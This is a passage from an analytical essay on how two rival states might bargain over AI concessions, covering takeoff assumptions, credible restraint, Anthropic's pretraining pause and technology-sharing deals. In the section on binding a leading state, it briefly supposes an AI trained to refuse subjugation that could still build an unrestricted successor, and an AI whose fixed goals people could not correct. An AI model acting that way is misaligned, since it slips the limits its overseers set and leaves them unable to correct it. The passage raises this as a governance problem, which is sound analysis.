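Domestic politics can also be an obstacle. In 1930, Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed another naval agreement. Many right-wing politicians and the army saw this as treason, and he faced an assassination attempt the same year. Even if a government gets an agreement accepted at home, its successor may not keep to it.

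Chadefaux also assumes that each state knows exactly what the other has, but A cannot see how efficiently B uses its chips. If better algorithms made B's chips ten times as productive, a limit on the number of chips would be far too generous, and A might not find out until the next crisis.

### Binding a state that is far ahead

If B gained a decisive lead despite all this, it would need another way to assure A that it would not use the lead to destroy or subjugate A. Patell and Guest examine this problem for the United States, whose rivals might start a war if they expected it to gain such a lead. Their analysis applies equally to B.

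A public promise is not enough, because it binds a state only if the state would lose more by breaking it than it could gain from domination. A dominant state would also have little reason to protect its reputation.

Spending a lot of money to show good intentions doesn't work either. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding war until its lead is complete, so it would be willing to spend just as much. Even if B's leaders are sincere, they may change their minds once they can dominate others, or someone else may replace them.

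Patell and Guest are more hopeful about arrangements that would take something valuable away from a state that broke its promise. B could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the network. If B attacked A, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This lets B use the chips for peaceful purposes indefinitely. But B might be able to recapture them, and chips that seem valuable today could be trivial to a state that advanced AI had made far richer.

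They also discuss weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked, and mechanisms that would automatically disable a state's own military data centres if it struck first. These systems would need to be very hard to deceive, because a state could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, or an enemy could fake a first strike by the state to disable its data centres.

Self-improvement also makes any guarantee built into the AI harder to maintain. B might train its current model to refuse to help subjugate another country, but the model could still help to build a successor without that restriction. Each generation would therefore also have to refuse to build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely hard. It could also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct an AI whose goals they had made permanent. A would also have to verify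 that B had no secret models without the guarantee, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout B.

They conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if A were certain that B would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, but easier if A were uncertain. Suppose A would lose 5 from subjugation and 0.5 from a war to prevent it, so A would fight if it thought the chance of subjugation was more than 10%. A thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all. If it is possible, there is a 50% chance that B will get it, and if B gets it, a 50% chance that B will use it against A. The overall chance is 12.5%, so A would fight. If B's safeguards reduced the last probability from 50% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5% and A would prefer peace, even though B's commitment was imperfect.

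Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI could itself help countries make binding commitments. A state deciding on a concession now cannot rely on this, because it would have to decide before knowing whether AI can help.

A could also offer restraint instead of a concession. If B wants A's model mainly because it fears what A will do with its lead, A could put some of its own chips in a third country, which might reassure B without speeding up B's research.

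### What happens if A refuses

Refusing a demand is A's best choice if B would accept the refusal and nothing else would change. In Fearon's model, A's half is worth 5 at parity if the division lasts forever, but less than 4.55 once A starts making concessions.

The comparison changes if A's position will get worse anyway. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) looks at 12 AI developers and finds that they later improved more in categories where they had been further behind the best models. The estimated coefficient is 0.48 and remains positive after accounting for the models' overall strength. Chance could explain some of this, since a model with an unluckily low score in one category will probably do better next time. Developers may also have caught up partly by copying. Still, the result suggests that followers tend to work on their weaknesses, including those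 a concession might have removed sooner.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that if computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A's refusal to hand over a model also does not stop B from copying A's work or stealing the weights, and it may give B more reason to steal them.

The cost of a concession is therefore the difference between what will happen with it and without it. Suppose B's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 60% by the next period if A refuses, and to 61% if A concedes. In Fearon's model, A loses 0.09 of one period's prize for each percentage point, so it loses 0.99 from the whole shift. But the concession causes only one of the 11 points. If B offers A something worth more than 0.09, A gains from the deal even though its position gets much worse. The exception is if that one point takes B over a threshold, as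 in the ridge example.

This comparison can also favour refusal. If B is making little progress on its own, nearly all of its later gains may come from the transfer. If B would eventually gain the same capability anyway, but A needs only six months to finish a new defence, even a short delay could be very valuable.

Refusing also has drawbacks besides losing what B offers. James reports that Chinese-made chips are taking over the Chinese market. Once B can make all the chips it needs, A can no longer bargain by threatening to stop the supply or promising to continue it. Chip sales might slow this process, though a government determined to become independent of foreign suppliers could buy A's chips while building its own industry.

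The worst possible result of refusing is war. If B is dissatisfied and willing to fight, A must choose at parity between a war worth 4.5 to it and a small concession worth up to 4.55. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to shoot in a crisis, so refusing could lead to a war that neither side had planned.

When A does not know how strong the amplification will be, it has good reason to postpone irreversible concessions. It can refuse to hand over a model today and agree next month, but once it does, it can never be sure of getting the weights back. However, waiting reduces what A can ask for the model. If B stays seven months behind, in seven months it will have a model as good as A's current best, and A will have to offer a newer one to get anything in return.

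## How the answer changes with assumptions about takeoff

A is uncertain about amplification mostly because it is uncertain about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of takeoff vary widely. Forethought contrasts its own results with two other views. Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software-driven acceleration would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Bostrom found it plausible that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. A has to answer B before it can settle this dispute, but it can vary one assumption at a time to find out which ones would change its answer.

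### Feedback, imitation and generation time

Over a few years, it makes little difference to a negotiator whether the feedback exponent ε is just above or just below 1. Suppose A and B develop AI in isolation, and software efficiency initially doubles every six months, as it has recently. If the two states bargain again after two years, B's gain from a small concession will have shrunk by 12% with an ε of 0.95 and grown by 16% with an ε of 1.05. With an ε of 1.39, the gain doubles in 11 months, and the growth equation goes to infinity before the end of the second year. With an ε of 2, the gain doubles in just over four months.

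B can stop the gap from widening if it copies fast enough. At the recent pace of progress, B's copying would have to be fast enough to halve the gap on its own every ten years if ε is 1.05, and every 15 months if ε is 1.39. If AI then takes over all the research and makes it eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median assumption, those halving times fall to 15 months with the lower ε and two months with the higher one.

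A has some control over how much B can copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the ways Chinese developers draw on American AI, partly because the United States could act to limit it. A may be able to offset the effect of a concession by making its other models harder to copy.

A capability gap grows more slowly when each round of self-improvement takes longer. If Burtsev's limit let the gap double with each six-month round, it could grow 64-fold in three years. With eight-month rounds, it could grow no more than 23-fold.

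### A ceiling on capability

AI capability presumably has some limit, which would stop a gap from widening forever. Suppose ε is 2, k is 1 per year, and both developers follow the growth equation until their capability reaches a limit of 100. If A starts at 1.05 and B at 1.00, A reaches the limit after 344 days. B is then at 17.4, so the gap peaks at 5.8-fold. B closes the gap 17 days later, when it also reaches the limit. A is more than twice as capable as B for less than four weeks.

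With these values of ε and k, the peak ratio is 1 plus the product of the lag in years and the limit. A's lead would therefore peak below 1.5-fold with a limit of 10, but at 477-fold with a limit of 10,000. When ε is 2, the growth equation gives a hyperbola, which Ord points out might describe AI progress well for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability. The limit matters much less when feedback is weaker. With a limit of 100, the same 5% lead peaks at 1.3-fold if ε is 1.39 and at 1.06-fold if ε is 1.05.

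Progress would probably slow down before software reached its efficiency ceiling. In Forethought's simulations, the returns to research, r, fall by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, and they reach zero at the ceiling. Starting from the median of 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress stops accelerating. If the ceiling is 6 to 16 factors of ten away, this happens once software is between 10 and about 460 times as efficient. By then, the growth rate would have risen by only 6 to 18% if ε was 1.05 at the start. With a constant time lag, the gap would therefore widen by only 6 to 18% before shrinking. The eightfold speed-up at the start would widen the gap far more.

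### The giver's starting lead

Now suppose A starts at 2 and B at 1, which puts B six months behind. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, estimated in October 2026 that the American lead over China was about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). With the limit at 100, A's lead peaks at 51-fold and takes six months to disappear. If A first gives B 9% more capability, the lag falls to five months and the peak to about 43-fold.

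If A starts at 1.05, the same gift changes which side leads. B goes from 1.00 to 1.09, which puts it 13 days ahead. It reaches the limit first, and at that moment it is 4.5 times as capable as A. Without the gift, A would have led by a factor of 5.8.

These ratios affect A's odds of winning a war even if capability adds little to military strength. If each extra 1% of capability adds only 0.2% to usable means, as in the earlier example, the gift lowers A's chance of winning at the peak from 83% to 82% when A has a six-month lead, and from 67% to 35% when the two sides are near parity. A small concession matters most near parity, where it can decide who leads.

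### Conversion time and the time between bargains

A small concession can also matter when A's lead lasts barely long enough to be useful. In the six-month example, A is at least ten times as capable as B for 166 days, but the 9% gift shortens this to 133 days. If A needed 150 days with a lead of that size to gain a decisive advantage, the gift would take away that opportunity. The gift would make no difference if A needed only a month, because it would still have enough time, or if it needed a year, because it never had that long. B might want the concession even if it remained far behind, because it would be safer.

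A can also tolerate a larger concession if the two states will bargain again soon. With an ε of 2, a 5% gain grows 13-fold in 0.9 years but only 1.9-fold in 0.45 years. In the slice calculation, A would accept a slice more than three times as large if the next bargain came after 0.45 years instead of 0.9, because it could still fight before most of the growth had happened. Without amplification, bargaining twice as often makes little difference, because A would concede slices about half as large twice as often.

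Frequent bargaining helps A only if A can tell how capable B has become. B might hide a sudden gain through several rounds, and A would then discover it no sooner than if they had met only once, later.

The table sorts these assumptions by outcome. In a gradual slide, B can demand a little more each time they bargain, and A does better by conceding than by fighting. In a jump, power shifts so much that A may prefer war.

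| Assumption | The concession fades | It starts a gradual slide | It creates a jump that can mean war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback exponent | Below 1 | Slightly above 1 | Well above 1 |
| Ceiling on capability | Both states reach it before the next bargain | Progress slows long before it | It is very high, and progress stays fast almost until it |
| Generation time | Long enough for imitation to keep up | Several months | Short, or quickly getting shorter |
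| Imitation | Faster than self-improvement | Slightly slower than self-improvement | Much slower than self-improvement |
| Conversion time | Longer than any lead lasts | Long, with military gains arriving bit by bit | Shorter than the lead |
| Giver's starting lead | Far longer than the head start it gives away | Long enough for one concession but not for many | Close to zero |
| Time between bargains | Long, if feedback is weak | Short compared with the time the gap takes to double | Long compared with the time the gap takes to double |

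Either fast imitation or a conversion time longer than any likely lead can be enough to make a concession fade. For self-improvement to turn a small concession into a jump, A would generally need to be near parity while feedback was strong, imitation slow and conversion fast. If each of these conditions had an independent 50% chance, all four would hold about 6% of the time. But they are probably not independent, because an AI that could greatly accelerate AI research might also shorten the time needed to develop a weapon. A threshold like the ridge in the earlier example can also produce a jump without self-improvement.

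### Anthropic's six-week delay

A state that slows its own developers gives its rival time rather than technology. One company's recent decision shows how hard such a concession is to measure. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model and requires a lot of data and computing power. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, puts the delay at six weeks or more. He calls this "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

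The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, arrived at a much smaller number. Its model implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to one training run, but Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with their current models, and a run that starts in January can use improvements found since November. The main loss is that the new model will start helping with research six weeks later. If it would make research 6% faster than the current model does, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days.

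A six-week loss would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but a loss of two to three days would use up less than 2%. The United States may have conceded even less, since its lead depends on its best developer, and other American companies could carry on as before. If A promised B such a pause in return for something, B would be wise to ask what A's researchers would do during it.

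A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it applies to every new model. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in the title is the shortest Amodei proposes for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

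If A's developers waited 60 days each time and B's did not, the resulting 126-day delay could use up more than two thirds of a six-month lead. If both sides waited, the gap would widen more slowly, and other concessions would set A back less.

A's lead also limits how far it can slow down alone. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic, arguing that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.5, nine times the chips make research three times as fast at equal capability. The United States could then slow to a third of its potential speed before an isolated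 China started to gain on it. If software reached a ceiling, the United States would still have an advantage, because it could use its extra chips to run more copies of an equally good model. Parrack considers objections, including that China might pool its chips when American companies can't, and that export controls might fail.

### Sharing technology to prevent a race

In most of the examples so far, B continues its research after the concession. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which B stops its research in return for a share of A's technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building weapons.

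In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI through research. Any discovery might produce "transformative AI", which gives the winner a lasting benefit and the other state a lasting loss. Research is expensive, and new technology sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and they race.

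The leader is then certain to win and suffers fewer accidents, while the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. But both may want this deal only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. In one example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI, and the loser loses four times as much as the winner gains. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both states prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share anything.

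Surprisingly, high stakes can make the deal possible by giving the leader good reason to make a concession. If the loser's loss is only as large as the winner's benefit, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because losing a race would not be bad enough.

Sharing technology can also work where paying the laggard would not. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing before then, so the leader has no reason to pay in the first place. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its word.

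Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up pursuing nuclear weapons. They argue that the superpowers agreed to share the technology because several countries were close to building a bomb. The evidence on the results is mixed. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

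This model does not include self-improvement, so even a laggard that is far behind makes discoveries as often as the leader when both are doing research. If self-improvement were strong, the laggard would be less likely to catch up from any given distance. The leader would then have less reason to share and the laggard less reason to hold out for a race, so the range of gaps at which a deal is possible would probably move closer to parity.

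Fast divergence would also leave less time to make the deal. Suppose both states would agree only while A is between 1.5 and 2.5 times as capable as B. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, a twofold gap would stay in that range indefinitely. With an ε of 2 and a 17-day lag, the gap would grow from 1.5 to 2.5 in 23 days. Diplomats who waited for clear proof that progress was accelerating would probably be too late. If they did agree in time, sharing would hold the gap constant.

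A deal may survive even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. Stafford and Trager find that this can happen when, for example, transformative AI is likely to be many periods away, because the laggard would have to fund research for a long time with little chance of winning. In a fast takeoff, the wait would be short, so cheating would be more attractive.

The model's most serious omission for A and B is war. In the model, the laggard accepts certain defeat because its only alternative is a race it would probably lose. A state that expected its rival's victory to be disastrous might instead attack the rival's data centres.

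### Deciding under uncertainty

A small chance of an explosive takeoff can justify refusing a concession, but only if the concession would substantially affect the outcome. Suppose B offers A something worth 0.1 periods of the prize for a concession that would normally reduce A's payoff by 0.01. In an explosive takeoff, A would lose 4.5 if B won, which is about the most A can lose from a concession at parity in Fearon's model.

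A's position relative to B can matter more than a precise forecast of takeoff. Near parity, the 9% gift lowered A's chance of winning by about 30 percentage points. If the concession has the same effect, A should refuse B's offer when it thinks an explosive takeoff is more than about 7% likely. With a six-month lead, the gift changed A's chance of winning by only one point. A would then lose no more than 0.045 on average even if an explosive takeoff were certain, so it should accept the offer whatever it believes about takeoff.

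A cannot rule out a 7% chance on present evidence. Forethought estimates about a 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress three years of progress into four months, and a 10% chance that it would compress ten years into the same period. In either case, a follower six months behind would not have begun to accelerate when the four months ended. Forethought does not expect a full year of progress at 30 times the recent pace without a major change in how AI works. None of these rough estimates is the probability that ε will be 2.

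A and B could also agree to prevent the explosive case. Ord mentions a limit on monthly capability gains as one possible restriction on self-improvement. If both states accepted such a limit and could verify it, A could risk a larger concession.

Very different expectations about takeoff can cause a war that neither state would start if the two agreed. In the example of Powell's condition for war, B has a 60% chance of winning now, and war is certain if A expects this to rise above 77.2% by the next period. Suppose B expects a rise to 65%, but A fears a rapid takeoff and expects 85%. Nothing B could offer today would satisfy A, so A attacks. B would see the attack as unprovoked, because it expected only a modest rise. If A had also expected 65%, the two could have settled.

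Underestimating B's rise can keep the peace. If A expects B's chance to rise to 65%, it makes a deal, and if the chance then rises to 85%, A ends up much weaker than it had planned for.

Delaney considers whether China would sabotage American AI projects to prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The danger is greatest if takeoff lasts months to years, because China would then have both a reason to act and time to do so. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that, if so, it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow American AI development substantially.

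China might not attack if it were confident of catching up, for instance by stealing American models. Delaney replies that China might still have too few chips to compete with the same models. But even misplaced confidence could keep China from attacking. A concession can therefore make war less likely by giving B a better reason to believe that it will not fall far behind, and a refusal can make war more likely.

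Delaney also observes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Their scepticism makes an early attack less likely. But if they are wrong, China may recognise the danger only when it has very little time left to negotiate.

Beliefs about who is stronger today can be just as dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Each side might then expect to win. A could try to correct B's beliefs by showing it test results, but B could not be sure that A had tested its best model, and the results might reveal the weakness B was looking for.
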